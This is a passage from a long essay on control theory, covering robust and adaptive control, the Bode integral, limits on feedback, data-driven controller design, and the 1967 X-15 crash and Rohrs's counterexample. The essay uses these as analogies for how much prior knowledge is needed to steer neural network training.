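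This is stronger than a record of successful tests because it covers infinitely many plants that nobody has tried. But the guarantee applies only if the real error is within the bound, which someone has to justify by physics or measurement. *MIMO Shaping with Uncertainty* also points out that the condition is conservative. It protects against every error of a given size, including errors the plant could never have, so a loop that fails the condition may still be stable.

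### An optimal controller without a safety margin

By the 1970s engineers could calculate the best controller for a given model. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, they start with an exact linear model of the plant and the random disturbances that affect it, then find the controller that minimizes a weighted average of squared error and squared effort. If sensors measure the plant's entire state, this controller is also robust. For a single input, the loop remains stable if the gain falls to just over half its modelled value or rises without limit, or if the phase lag grows by up to 60 degrees.

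Sensors usually report only part of the state. The controller then estimates the rest by running a copy of the model alongside the plant. John Doyle showed in 1978 that this step can remove the safety margin. His example was a small unstable plant with two state variables, only one of which the sensor reports. Let m be the real strength of the control input divided by its strength in the model. Then m is 1 if the model is right, and the loop can be stable only if

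m < 1 + 1/(df).

The designer's settings determine d and f, which are always greater than 4. A heavier penalty on errors makes f larger, and assuming stronger disturbances makes d larger. The controller is optimal for its model at every setting, but the loop becomes unstable if the input is too much stronger than modelled. The limit is 6.25% when d and f are both close to 4, 1% when both are 10, and 0.01% when both are 100.

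A suitably chosen PID controller can keep the same plant stable at any m above about a third. Doyle suggested making LQG controllers more robust by designing the estimator for fictitious extra disturbances, so that the estimator is no longer optimal for the model. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) advise students to spend the time these methods save on checking whether the resulting controller is good.

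Doyle's controller fails only because its model is wrong, as those who demand a complete model could point out. But no measurement of a physical plant is exact, and an error of one part in ten thousand can make this design fail completely. In practice, the designer would have gained more from a rough estimate of the model's error than from making the error ten times smaller.

### The Bode integral

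Feedback also has a cost that no choice of controller can avoid. Hendrik Bode found a formula for it while studying feedback amplifiers. For a stable loop built from stable parts,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0,

where ω is frequency in radians per second (one cycle is about 6.28 radians). The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. The formula therefore means that every improvement at some frequencies is paid for by an equal deterioration at others. It applies to any linear controller, provided that the loop's response fades quickly enough at high frequencies. Other theorems limit every possible kind of feedback.

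Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture he first gave in 1989, calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares a control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. He argues that the dirt has to fit within the available bandwidth, his term for the range of frequencies below the limit beyond which a physical system becomes unpredictable. Every physical system has such a limit. Spreading the dirt unnoticeably thinly over the infinite range of higher frequencies, though possible in principle, would require precise control of the loop over a very wide range.

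Suppose a designer wants to cut disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies up to 10, and understands the plant well up to 40. The cut removes 10 × ln 10, or 23 units, of dirt. Spread evenly between 10 and 40, this dirt makes disturbances in that range 2.15 times as large as without feedback. If the designer understood the plant up to 110, the same cut would make disturbances between 10 and 110 only 1.26 times as large. A better model, along with hardware that behaves predictably over a wider range, therefore allows better control. A designer who doesn't understand the plant at higher frequencies can still reduce disturbances usefully, but not by as much.

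Unstable plants are harder to control because they start with dirt to dispose of. If a plant has one unstable tendency that grows at rate p, the integral equals πp instead of zero. With an available bandwidth of Ω, the lowest level at which the designer can hold S throughout that range is

e^(πp/Ω).

Stein applies this to balancing a stick on one's hand. A stick of length ℓ with its weight at the top falls at the rate p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and he estimates that people can make accurate corrections up to about two cycles a second. For a stick one metre long, S is at least 2.2. For a ten-centimetre stick the minimum is about 12, so even slight imperfections in the person's corrections will make it fall. Practice or a cleverer strategy can lower these minimums only by increasing the bandwidth.

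The designers of the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, met the same limit. Its instability grew at a rate of 6 per second in some conditions, about as fast as a one-foot stick falls over. Fuselage flexing and computer speed limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Stein calculated that no controller meeting the performance target could keep the peak of S below about 1.75. The best phase margin he found for a practical design was 35 degrees, but the military specification required 45.

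Several teams using automated design software had missed the problem, and they did not accept that the limit was real until late in the project, after heated arguments. The aircraft flew because the authorities relaxed its specification, and it completed 374 test flights without incident. Stein's calculation needed only the rate of the instability, the available bandwidth and the performance target. A few rough facts about the plant were enough to show what was impossible, which the detailed design tools had hidden.

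All these calculations describe a linear system, but real equipment has limited force and speed. If an unstable plant drifts far enough, no control action within those limits can bring it back. An early Saab Gripen, an unstable fighter aircraft, crashed on landing in 1989 after its control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the loop began to oscillate. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons before another redesign succeeded. A controller can therefore have good margins for small movements and still fail when a pilot makes a large one.

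Stein sees the same pattern in the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The reactor was stable at full power but unstable at low power, where more steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which produced still more steam. Operating rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts for long. On the night of the accident, the operators ran it at about 200 megawatts and switched off circuits that would have shut it down automatically. When the power began to rise, the control system inserted its available rods at full speed, which was too slow. Stein blames the designers as well as the operators, because the designers relied on written rules to prevent operation at unsafe power levels when they could have built hardware to enforce the limit.

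## How little a controller must know in advance

Robust control starts from an approximate model and a bound on its error. For some simple systems, mathematicians have worked out how much of this information a designer needs. Sometimes the designer needs almost none of it, and sometimes a complete model, depending on the system and on what the controller has to achieve.

### Control without knowing which way to push

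Black had to know whether raising the input of his amplifier raised or lowered the output. The control theorist A. S. Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could do without this fact, as *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts. The mathematician Roger Nussbaum proved him wrong in 1983, using a plant with a single state variable x:

dx/dt = ax + qu.

Here u is the control input. The designer knows neither a nor q, only that q is not zero. If a is positive, x grows when left alone. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025) gives a simple controller of Nussbaum's type:

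u = N(k)x, dk/dt = x², N(k) = k sin √k.

The number k is a running total of x², so it rises whenever x is not zero. As k rises, N swings between positive and negative values of growing size, so the controller pushes x one way, then the other, harder each time.

A little calculus shows why the swings must end. If k starts at 0 and x at x₀, then

x² = x₀² + 2ak + 2q ∫₀ᵏ N(s) ds.

The integral swings up and down by amounts that grow faster than k, so the right-hand side must reach zero at some finite k, whatever the values of a and q. Since x² cannot be negative, k never passes that value, and x decays to zero as k approaches it.

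Suppose a is 1 and x starts at 1. If q is −1, the first push goes the right way, and x peaks at about 1.5. If q is +1, the first push makes matters worse, and x reaches about 8.4 before N changes sign and brings it back. The total k settles at about 2.6 in the first case and 16 in the second. Both settings work, but neither is enough to determine a or q.

Mårtensson (1985), in *Adaptive Stabilization of General, Multivariable, Continuous- or Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, extended the idea to linear plants with any number of variables, inputs and outputs. For plants with one input and one output, designers of adaptive controllers had traditionally assumed that they knew the plant's order (the number of its state variables), the sign of its immediate response, and its relative degree, which is roughly how many stages of accumulation lie between input and output. They also assumed that the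 plant's hidden variables would not grow while its output stayed at zero. Mårtensson replaced these four assumptions with one, that the designer knows the order of some fixed linear controller that would stabilize the plant. A controller of order zero has no memory and only multiplies the measured outputs by fixed numbers, called gains.

Mårtensson's controller finds its settings by search. Each combination of settings is a point in a space with one dimension per setting, and Mårtensson defines a path that passes arbitrarily close to every point in that space. The controller moves along the path as its running total of squared inputs and outputs rises, so it keeps moving until those signals die down. Settings close to a working combination also work, so the path crosses regions of working settings infinitely often. Inside such a region the signals shrink exponentially and the total almost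 stops rising. Mårtensson also makes the movement slower as the total grows, so the controller eventually enters a working region and stops before leaving it.

If the designer doesn't know the plant's order, the controller can search through the possible orders too. The designer then has to assume only that the plant is linear and unchanging and that some linear controller would stabilize it, which is far less than a complete model.

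Mårtensson called his controller "absolutely useless for every practical purpose" and valued it only as a proof that such control is possible. In *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, Fu and Barmish (1986) simulated a controller of Mårtensson's type on Nussbaum's one-variable plant, with a = 1, q = −1 and x starting at 1. The output peaked at 300,000 before the controller found a setting that worked. They also added a small ripple to the measurements of a Nussbaum-type controller. Because the measured output then never settled at zero, the running total kept rising and the controller kept swinging back to the wrong sign.

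A peak of 300,000 is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the signals stay finite and eventually die away. Keeping behaviour within stated limits is a stronger requirement. It is the least demanding of the three standards of success, but it still takes more knowledge than Mårtensson's controller uses.

Fu and Barmish got a better guarantee by assuming more. They assume the designer knows an upper limit on the plant's order and a closed, bounded set that contains its parameters. A finite list of gains then covers every possible plant. The controller tries the gains in turn and drops one if the output has not shrunk by a set factor after a set time. With exact measurements, the state never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting size, and it shrinks exponentially. But these assumptions exclude plants with the kind of very fast dynamics that designers often leave out of their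 models.

### The most that feedback can do

Linear plants are easy in one respect: a controller that works for small signals also works for large ones. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied a plant that need not be linear:

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + noise.

The output y is a single number, the noise is bounded, and the designer does not know the function f. If the designer did know it, setting u to −f(y) would cancel it and leave only the noise. Xie and Guo assume just a limit L on how steep f can be over long distances. For any two outputs x and y,

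|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| + c,

where c is some constant. They proved that one feedback law keeps the output bounded for every such f if L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. At or above that value, every feedback law fails for some f. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) calls the number the Xie–Guo constant.

Under the successful law, the controller finds the past output closest to the present one and assumes that f has the same value at both. It then chooses u to cancel that value and bring the next output to the middle of the range visited so far. The middle is the safest target because the next guess will depend on having a past output nearby.

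The limit depends on how fast two quantities grow relative to each other. Let e be the distance by which the latest output lies outside the earlier range, and let r be the width of the range once it includes that output. The nearest past output is e away from the latest one, so the guess can be wrong by up to Le, ignoring the noise and c. The controller aims at the middle of the range, r/2 from either end, so the next output can fall outside the range by at most Le − r/2. The table shows this worst case, starting from two outputs one unit apart.

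| Step | Distance outside the range, L = 2 | Distance outside the range, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 12.6 |
| 5 | inside the range | 26.9 |

When L is 2, the range soon becomes so wide that the error cannot carry the output past its end. The output then returns to familiar territory, where the guesses improve. When L is 3, the errors grow faster than the range. Combining two successive steps gives

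e(next) = (L + ½) e − L e(previous).

Below 3/2 + √2, the solutions of this equation oscillate or die away, so the output cannot keep escaping, but at or above that value the solutions can grow forever.

The negative half of the theorem covers every rule for choosing u from past observations, including rules that need unlimited memory and computing power. A better algorithm would not help, because the past observations lack the necessary information. But this is a worst-case result, which shows that each rule fails for at least one f and not that such functions are common in practice.

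More prior knowledge raises the limit. Xie and Guo consider a designer who knows that f is symmetric, so its value at y also gives its value at −y. Each new output then widens the familiar range at both ends. The equation becomes e(next) = L(e − e(previous)), and the limit rises to 4.

The number 4 also appears in a problem where the designer knows much more. In a survey of this research, Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, describes the plant

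y(t+1) = θ f(y(t)) + u(t) + noise,

where f is known and grows like yᵇ, and only the coefficient θ is unknown. If the exponent b is below 4, the controller can estimate θ as it goes and keep the plant stable. If b is 4 or more, then under any feedback law there is some chance that the output will run away faster than exponentially.

A rough calculation shows where this limit comes from. After a step from a large output y(previous), noise of ordinary size leaves an error of about 1/y(previous)ᵇ in the estimate of θ. The present output y multiplies that error by yᵇ, so the next output is about (y/y(previous))ᵇ. Its logarithm therefore satisfies the same equation as e in the symmetric problem, with b in place of L. Without noise, the controller could calculate θ exactly from one step and so handle any exponent.

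The kind of uncertainty a designer faces matters as well as the amount. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*, studies the case where the designer does not know the exponent either. If the exponent could be any value in an interval, however short, the limit falls from 4 to 3√3/2, or about 2.6. If it comes from a known finite list, the limit stays at 4. A designer who knows that the exponent is either 3 or 3.1 can therefore stabilize the plant, but one who knows only that it lies between 3 and 3.1 cannot be sure of stabilizing it. The designer cannot tell a larger coefficient from a larger exponent by observing a single step, yet the two have very different effects when the output is larger.

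Measuring too rarely also limits what a controller can stabilize. Guo describes a plant that changes continuously, dx/dt = f(x) + u, where f is unknown but |f(x)| is at most L|x| + c. The controller measures x every h seconds and holds u constant in between. It can stabilize every such plant if Lh is below log 4, or about 1.39, but no controller can if Lh is above 7.53. If L is 2 per second, measuring every 0.69 seconds is frequent enough, and measuring every 3.8 seconds is not. Guo left the cases in between open. A designer who can't learn more about a plant can sometimes compensate by measuring it more often.

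### Data that settle the controller but not the system

So far the controllers have learned while running. A designer can also collect data first, choose a controller and leave it alone, which is closer to how developers choose a training set. van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, worked out what the data must contain. They study linear systems

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t),

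in which x lists n state variables, u lists m inputs, and the designer knows neither of the matrices A and B. Many pairs of matrices may fit the recorded data. The data are informative for a goal if one controller achieves it for every system that fits. The designer need not know which of these systems is the real one.

Suppose the real system is x(t+1) = u(t), with one variable and one input. The designer starts it at x = 0, applies u = 1 and observes x = 1. Every system of the form

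x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t)

fits this observation, whatever the value of a, because a was multiplied by zero. Each of these systems is easy to stabilize on its own by setting u to −ax. But the designer has to choose one gain K, with u = Kx, for all of them. The state then changes by a factor of a + K at each step, and it dies away only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. For a = 1, K must be between −2 and 0. For a = −1, it must be between 0 and 2. No gain does both.

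One further step from x = 1 would reveal a, but repeating the experiment from x = 0 would not, just as a trainer could not find out from more red squares whether the network had learned "red" or "square".

In another of their examples, the data leave the system undetermined and still determine a good controller. The system has two state variables and one input, so A and B contain six unknown numbers. The designer observes two steps:

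| State before | Input | State after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 | (0.5, 1) |
| (0.5, 1) | −1 | (−0.25, 1) |

The two observations give four equations for six unknowns, so infinitely many systems fit them, including the real one, which is unstable. Yet the rule u = −x₁ − 0.5x₂ stabilizes all of these systems. In both observed states, the rule gives exactly the input that the designer used. Any other state is a combination of those two, and because the system is linear, its response under the rule is the same combination of the two observed responses. The designer can therefore predict what will happen under this rule without knowing the effect of other inputs.

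The general theorem has the same requirement. A gain can stabilize every system that fits the data only if, for each state, some combination of the data pairs that state with the input the gain would apply. The resulting behaviour must also be stable. The designer needs n + m independent observations to identify the system completely, but n can be enough to stabilize it.

Optimal control requires more information from the data. The cost, as in LQG control, is a weighted combination of squares, here of the states and inputs over all future time. Van Waarde and colleagues prove that the data must identify both A and B, except when every system that fits has the same A, the system settles down without any control, and the state adds nothing to the cost from the first step onwards. Doing nothing is then optimal, so the effect of the inputs does not matter. In every other case, two systems that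 fit the data can have different optimal controllers, and the designer can't tell which one to use.

Certifying a system can also require more knowledge than controlling it. A designer with a control input can sometimes stabilize a system without identifying it. But suppose a linear system has no inputs and the designer only wants to show that it will settle down by itself. According to another theorem in the same paper, the data can show this only if they identify the system completely. If some direction of the state never appears in the data, the system might grow without limit in that direction.

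These results assume linear systems and perfect measurements. In a later survey, *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) extend the approach to noisy data. They also argue that whether engineers should build a model from the data first or go straight to a controller is less fundamental than whether the data contain enough information for the task, since neither method can work without it. This seems right, and it applies to the argument over complete models too. A designer needs to know more only if the remaining possibilities call for different actions.

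### Prior knowledge in place of data

Partial knowledge of a system can replace some observations. Lin and Huang (2026), in *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System*, consider the case where the designer knows B, the direct effect of the inputs, but not A. Identifying the system then takes n independent observations instead of n + m.

In their example, a system with two variables runs for three steps. Its states are (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 2) and (8, 4), and the input at each step equals the first variable. The first variable doubles at every step, but the data do not show whether the system or the input causes the doubling. No single gain stabilizes every system that fits the data, and running the same experiment for longer would not help.

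Now suppose the designer knows that the input is added to both variables. Subtracting it shows that the first variable would have stayed constant without the input, which therefore caused the doubling. Setting the input to minus half the first variable makes that variable halve at each step instead. For equal weights on squared states and squared inputs, this is also the optimal controller. The same three steps, useless without this one fact about the system, are now enough even for the most demanding goal.

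Vaguer knowledge can help too. *Data-Driven Stabilization Using Prior Knowledge on Stabilizability and Controllability* (2025) assumes only that some controller could stabilize the real system. This rules out systems that fit the data but cannot be stabilized, so the data generally have to meet weaker conditions. However, combining data with prior knowledge may not produce a complete model. *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (2026) gives an example of a four-variable system that cannot be identified from three samples and some knowledge of its structure.

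In the same way, knowing the rival features let the trainer in the red-square example manage with only a few blue squares.

### What these systems lack

A neural network differs from these toy systems in several ways, most of which make it harder to steer. It has millions or billions of parameters, whereas Xie and Guo's plant has one variable. Liu (2026) extends their theorem to plants with any number of variables in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*. The limit on L never rises as variables are added, and it approaches 1. It is below 1.141 with 100 variables and below 1.01975 with 1,000.

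A plant whose L is below 1 stays bounded without any control. So with 1,000 variables, feedback that relies only on a slope limit extends the range of manageable plants by less than 2%. This is the best evidence in this branch of mathematics for the view that steering a large system takes a great deal of prior knowledge. But it is again a worst case over every function within the slope limit. Real networks are strongly biased toward some functions, and in the one-variable problem, knowing a single fact about the shape of f raised the limit on L from 2.91 to 4. The result is a good reason to learn about a network's structure, but it does not show that this knowledge must be complete.

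Liu's controller also has a separate input for every variable and can add any amount to each. Trainers can influence a network's dispositions only through the examples and the scoring, and the resulting changes may also affect behaviour they were not thinking about.

Measuring a network is also harder. The controllers of Nussbaum and of Xie and Guo observe the plant's whole state, but trainers see only how a network responds to the inputs they try. Developers can read every parameter, but nobody can yet reliably infer a disposition from them. Van Waarde and colleagues show that partial observation can matter a great deal even in a linear system. If the controller sees only the outputs, and the recorded inputs were all varied independently, the data must identify the system completely before a designer can be sure of stabilizing it.

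The goal is also simpler in the toy systems. Their controllers keep a number bounded or bring it to zero, and they can calculate the error at every step, while trainers often have no exact measure of the disposition they want. The theorems also assume that feedback never stops, but developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it. Any later correction has to wait for new training or come from outside the model.

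The controllers in these theorems get a single run and have to recover from every mistake, but a developer can save a copy of a network before training it on a set of data and go back to that copy if the result is bad. Control theorists have begun to use something similar. Wakaiki (2026), in *Data-Driven Stabilization of Continuous-Time Systems with Noisy Input-Output Data*, combines several short runs of an unstable plant, because in one long run the output might grow too large before the designer had collected enough data.

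## The X-15 crash and the failure of adaptive controllers

Engineers use adaptive control for plants they cannot describe well in advance. An early adaptive controller flew in the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, and contributed to a crash that killed the pilot, Michael Adams, on 15 November 1967. In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs, a doctoral student at MIT, found that newer designs could also fail, despite having proofs of stability. The proofs assumed a plant without the small, fast component that Rohrs added.

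### The MH-96 and its rule for the gain

The X-15 dropped from a B-52 bomber at 45,000 feet and could climb above 350,000 feet (107 km), where its control surfaces had almost no air to push against. On the way down, the surfaces became powerful again within a minute or two. A gain high enough for thin air would be far too high in the denser air below. Engineers usually handle this with a table of gains for different speeds and altitudes, and building one requires good aerodynamic data.

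The MH-96, which Honeywell built and NASA flew only in the third X-15, did not use the table. It compared the aircraft's measured rate of turn in each axis with the rate the pilot had asked for, and moved the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. A circuit called the gain changer set this proportion, the gain. It isolated the frequencies at which the loop would first become unstable and compared the signal's strength there with a fixed threshold. It raised the gain when the signal was below the threshold and lowered it when the signal was above. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the aim was to keep the gain as high as possible at all times, with a gain margin of nearly zero. The MH-96 was in effect running the Ziegler–Nichols test continuously.

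The X-15's adaptive controller, the MH-96, worked well for years. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) records 65 flights, beginning in December 1961, with only two lasting faults that affected performance. Pilots rated the MH-96 aircraft about as highly as the other X-15s in most phases of flight. They rated it more highly above the atmosphere and during re-entry, when the controller damped out oscillations before the air thickened. In a simulator, engineers altered the aircraft's stability until nobody could fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96. The engineers concluded that designing a satisfactory system had not required accurate aerodynamic data.

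The designers did need other knowledge. Late in development, a simpler controller with lower gains than the MH-96 made the tail surfaces of an X-15 vibrate at their natural frequency. The MH-96 therefore needed a filter to block that frequency, but the filter added so much lag that the loop oscillated. The engineers had to lower the whole range of gains to get an acceptable compromise.

The gain changer also depended on a clean signal. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements all contained some of the frequencies it monitored, so it often reduced the gain when the loop was in no danger of becoming unstable. Raising the gain too far was a worse error. A large, slow signal could drive the electronics to their limits and hide a small, fast oscillation. The gain changer then detected no oscillation and raised the gain past the point of instability. The oscillation grew until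 the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could, and then sustained itself. On two flights this left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline of the last flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Adams dropped from the B-52 at 10:30:07 and began to climb. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began to arc and sent electrical noise through the aircraft. This was the experiment's first flight to high altitude, and managers had not required tests of such equipment under those conditions.

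Thompson and Welsh found that the noise repeatedly drove the gains below their proper level and slowed their recovery. The gains also determined when the MH-96 engaged the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air, so Adams had those rockets only intermittently. At 10:31:28 he reported warning lights for the computer and the instruments. He then switched his main attitude indicator to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally.

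Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 Adams rocked the wings for an experiment, and the nose began to drift right. At 10:32:28 he reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers. Ground controllers had seen their data turn erratic, and one had noticed signs of a control problem, but they told Adams three times in the next minute that he was doing well. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft, Sometimes the Rocket Plane Wins* reports that the accident board later recommended putting a heading indicator in the control room.

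At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the rockets with a separate stick. Barshi and colleagues think he forgot to disengage the MH-96, which the procedure required, and that he read the indicator as if it were still in its normal mode. At 10:33:39 he said the controls felt "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 he said he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and diving at nearly five times the speed of sound.

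Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, moving the tail surfaces at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The X-15 used these surfaces for both pitch and roll, so the oscillation left little capacity to damp either motion or respond to the pilot. The aircraft broke up at 10:34:54, at about 65,000 feet.

### How the accounts divide the blame

According to Popular Science, the original investigation counted vertigo among the causes. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. They blame first the untested experiment, then the aircraft's design and the ground controllers, which together failed to warn him that his controls and instruments were unreliable. They judge that he would very likely have survived if the ground controllers had aborted the mission. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi,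 2014) likewise traces the loss to combined electrical, instrument and control failures. The MH-96 still mattered, since Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up itself to its oscillations.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, a group at MIT, focused their account of the crash on the controller. For *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, they simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 on a computer. They wrote that no flight recordings of the crash were available, and they took the order of events from the radio transcript. To represent the electrical disturbance, they reduced the effect of one of the two tail surfaces by 80%. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive, with the gain oscillating. Unlike Adams's aircraft, it never came out of the spin. The group concluded that the failure had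 changed the aircraft too much for the MH-96 to cope by adjusting its gains.

NASA's account is better supported. In 1970, Thompson and Welsh published data from the flight that show noise disturbing the gains. The MIT simulation shows only that a different fault could have led to a similar crash. The MIT group's later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), presents its analysis more cautiously, as a study of what might have happened.

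### What the redesigned controller knew

Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller and repeated the simulated failure. The aircraft stayed stable and completed its flight almost as well as it had without the fault.

The new controller used much more knowledge than the old one. Its designers chose ten points along the planned flight, worked out a linear model of the aircraft at each, and calculated an optimal controller for each model. The adaptive part only corrected these controllers. It accounted for how motion in one axis affects the others, which way each control surface acts and how far it can move. When a surface reached its limit, the controller calculated how much of the error this had caused and adapted only to the rest. It also had a preset bound on the size of its adjustable parameters. The designers did not need to know in advance which surface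 would weaken or by how much.

The MIT group's simulation is too narrow to support its conclusion that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with modern controllers. The group tested a control surface losing its effect, a fault the designers had already allowed for, on only one planned flight. It did not simulate noise in the electronics. The result is better evidence that a few well-chosen facts and limits can make an adaptive controller much safer without a complete model.

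### Rohrs's counterexample

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. By 1980 several groups had proved that newer adaptive controllers would keep an unknown linear plant stable, provided the designer knew the plant's exact relative degree and an upper limit on its order. Rohrs (1982), *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, examined what happens when the real plant doesn't meet these conditions. The best-known version of this work is Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

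In their main example the designer assumes a plant with one state variable,

dy/dt = −y + 2u,

without knowing the two numbers in it. The output y should follow a target y_M, which responds to the command r according to

dy_M/dt = −3y_M + 3r.

The controller sets u = k_r r + k_y y and adjusts its two gains from the error e = y − y_M:

dk_r/dt = −re, dk_y/dt = −ye.

The ideal gains, k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1, make the plant behave exactly like the target. If the plant is as assumed, the error decays to zero from any starting point.

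The simulated plant also contained a fast lag, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), between the controller and the output. The lag settles about fifteen times as fast as the rest of the plant. It changes the strength of a signal that varies at one radian per second by less than 1% and delays it by 7.5 degrees. But it also raises the relative degree from one to three, which limits how strong the feedback can be. The assumed plant is stable for every negative k_y, whereas the real one becomes unstable at about −17.

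Rohrs and colleagues started the gains at workable values, k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, and held the command at 2. They added a small ripple, 0.5 sin 8t, to the measured output. The output settled into a steady oscillation and seemed to be under control, but k_y kept drifting downwards, and after roughly nine minutes of simulated time the loop became unstable.

The adjustment rule causes the drift. The ripple appears both in the measured output and in the error, so their product contains the square of the ripple, which is never negative. On average this pushes k_y down. The other gain rises to compensate, because the average output is correct whenever k_r + k_y is one half:

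| k_y | k_r | Average output | Assumed plant | Real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | correct | stable | stable |
| −10 | 10.5 | correct | stable | stable |
| −18 | 18.5 | would be correct | stable | unstable |

A smaller ripple only delays the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the ripple's size at the output, so a ripple one tenth as large would take a hundred times as long to cause failure, or about sixteen hours.

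A constant disturbance had the same effect. With a command of zero and a disturbance of 3, the remaining error is about 3/(1 − 2k_y), which falls from 1.3 to below 0.1 as k_y nears −17. Anyone judging the controller by its error would have seen it improve until shortly before it failed.

The loop could also fail much faster. At 16.1 radians per second the real plant delays a signal by half a cycle, so a correction at that frequency reinforces the error. When the command contained a large oscillation at this frequency, the system became unstable within 20 seconds, even though the gains were still at values that would have been safe if held fixed. A slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second did not destabilize it.

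Rohrs first concluded that nobody could use such adaptive controllers with confidence, because they would become unstable "with a high probability". In the 1983 version of their paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues would not count them as serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 version, which had the same title, was milder and accepted adaptive controllers where engineers had a fallback, such as a known stable controller to switch to.

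### Åström's reply and the repairs

In a commentary printed directly after the paper, Åström accepted the simulations but thought the explanation incomplete. Rohrs and colleagues had emphasized that the adjustment rule can turn a small, persistent error into an unlimited change in the gains. Åström attributed the trouble to the constant command, which provides enough information to determine only one parameter, while the controller was adjusting two. The gains could therefore settle anywhere along a line, and a disturbance could push them along it. As in the red-square problem, every pair of gains in the table gives the same average output under a constant command, so running longer under that command doesn't help distinguish them.

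Åström's remedy was to vary the command slowly enough not to excite the fast lag but strongly enough to outweigh the disturbances. With gains of −10 and 10.5, the loop responds about seven times as fast as the target, so a changing command reveals the mistake and the controller can correct it. He summed up his advice for engineers who cannot choose the command as "don't fit a model to bad data": they should check whether the command carries enough information and, if it doesn't, add a small test signal or stop the controller from adapting.

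Rohrs and colleagues agreed that informative commands help but warned that the protection they give may be extremely small. The fast command that destabilized their example was informative by the usual definition, so the information must also be at low frequencies. They rejected another popular remedy, filtering the error, because it only lowered the frequency at which the system failed.

Limiting the gains stops the drift directly. In this example, a rule that k_y may not fall below −5 would still allow the ideal value of −1 and leave a gain margin of about 3.4. Dydek and colleagues' controller applies this kind of limit through a correction that acts only when the parameters exceed a preset size. To set this limit, the designer needs to know roughly how much feedback the plant can tolerate, which is far less than a full description of the fast lag.

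Slower adaptation also helps. If both adjustment rules run at a tenth of the speed, the gains hardly change during one cycle of a fast oscillation, so the loop behaves much like one with fixed gains. But slow adaptation alone is not enough, because the drift continues at a tenth of its former rate.

Engineers kept working on adaptive control after the crash. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller that borrows from the X-15's and was designed for the Space Launch System, a large rocket.

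### Valid proofs and an untested assumption

The stability proofs were correct, but they applied only to plants whose relative degree the designer knew, and Rohrs's plant was not one of them. An ordinary test would probably not have revealed this. In most tests, engineers use steady or slowly changing commands, run the controller for minutes and judge it by its output, which the missing lag barely affects under those conditions. An engineer could have found the problem by measuring the plant's response at higher frequencies, or by watching k_y instead of the output.

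Those who demand a complete model can fairly say that the missing detail was the one that mattered, and that no amount of good tracking would have revealed it. But Rohrs and colleagues thought it futile to model the fast dynamics fully, since every physical plant has more of them at higher frequencies. Robust control keeps feedback weak wherever the model is poor, but the adaptive designs had dropped this precaution, since nothing in them limited how strong the feedback could become.

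In the X-15 case, by contrast, the engineers had warning. They had seen on the simulator, and again in flight, that the MH-96 could saturate and lose control. Yet the only functional change they made to it during the programme was to remove two functions before its tenth flight, and neither was related to saturation.

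## Chicken breeding and the 1970 maize blight

Breeders change animals and plants by choosing which ones reproduce, and for most of history they did so without knowing what a gene was. Modern breeders use more mathematics, but it describes how traits vary and run in families and includes almost nothing about what genes do inside the body. Like someone training a neural network, a breeder can select for good results without designing the mechanism that produces them. With this partial knowledge, chicken breeders produced birds that grow more than four times as fast as those of the 1950s, but they also gave many birds bad legs and failing hearts, which later breeders partly corrected. Maize breeders, who also selected by results, left most of the American crop vulnerable to a single fungus.

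### The breeder's equation

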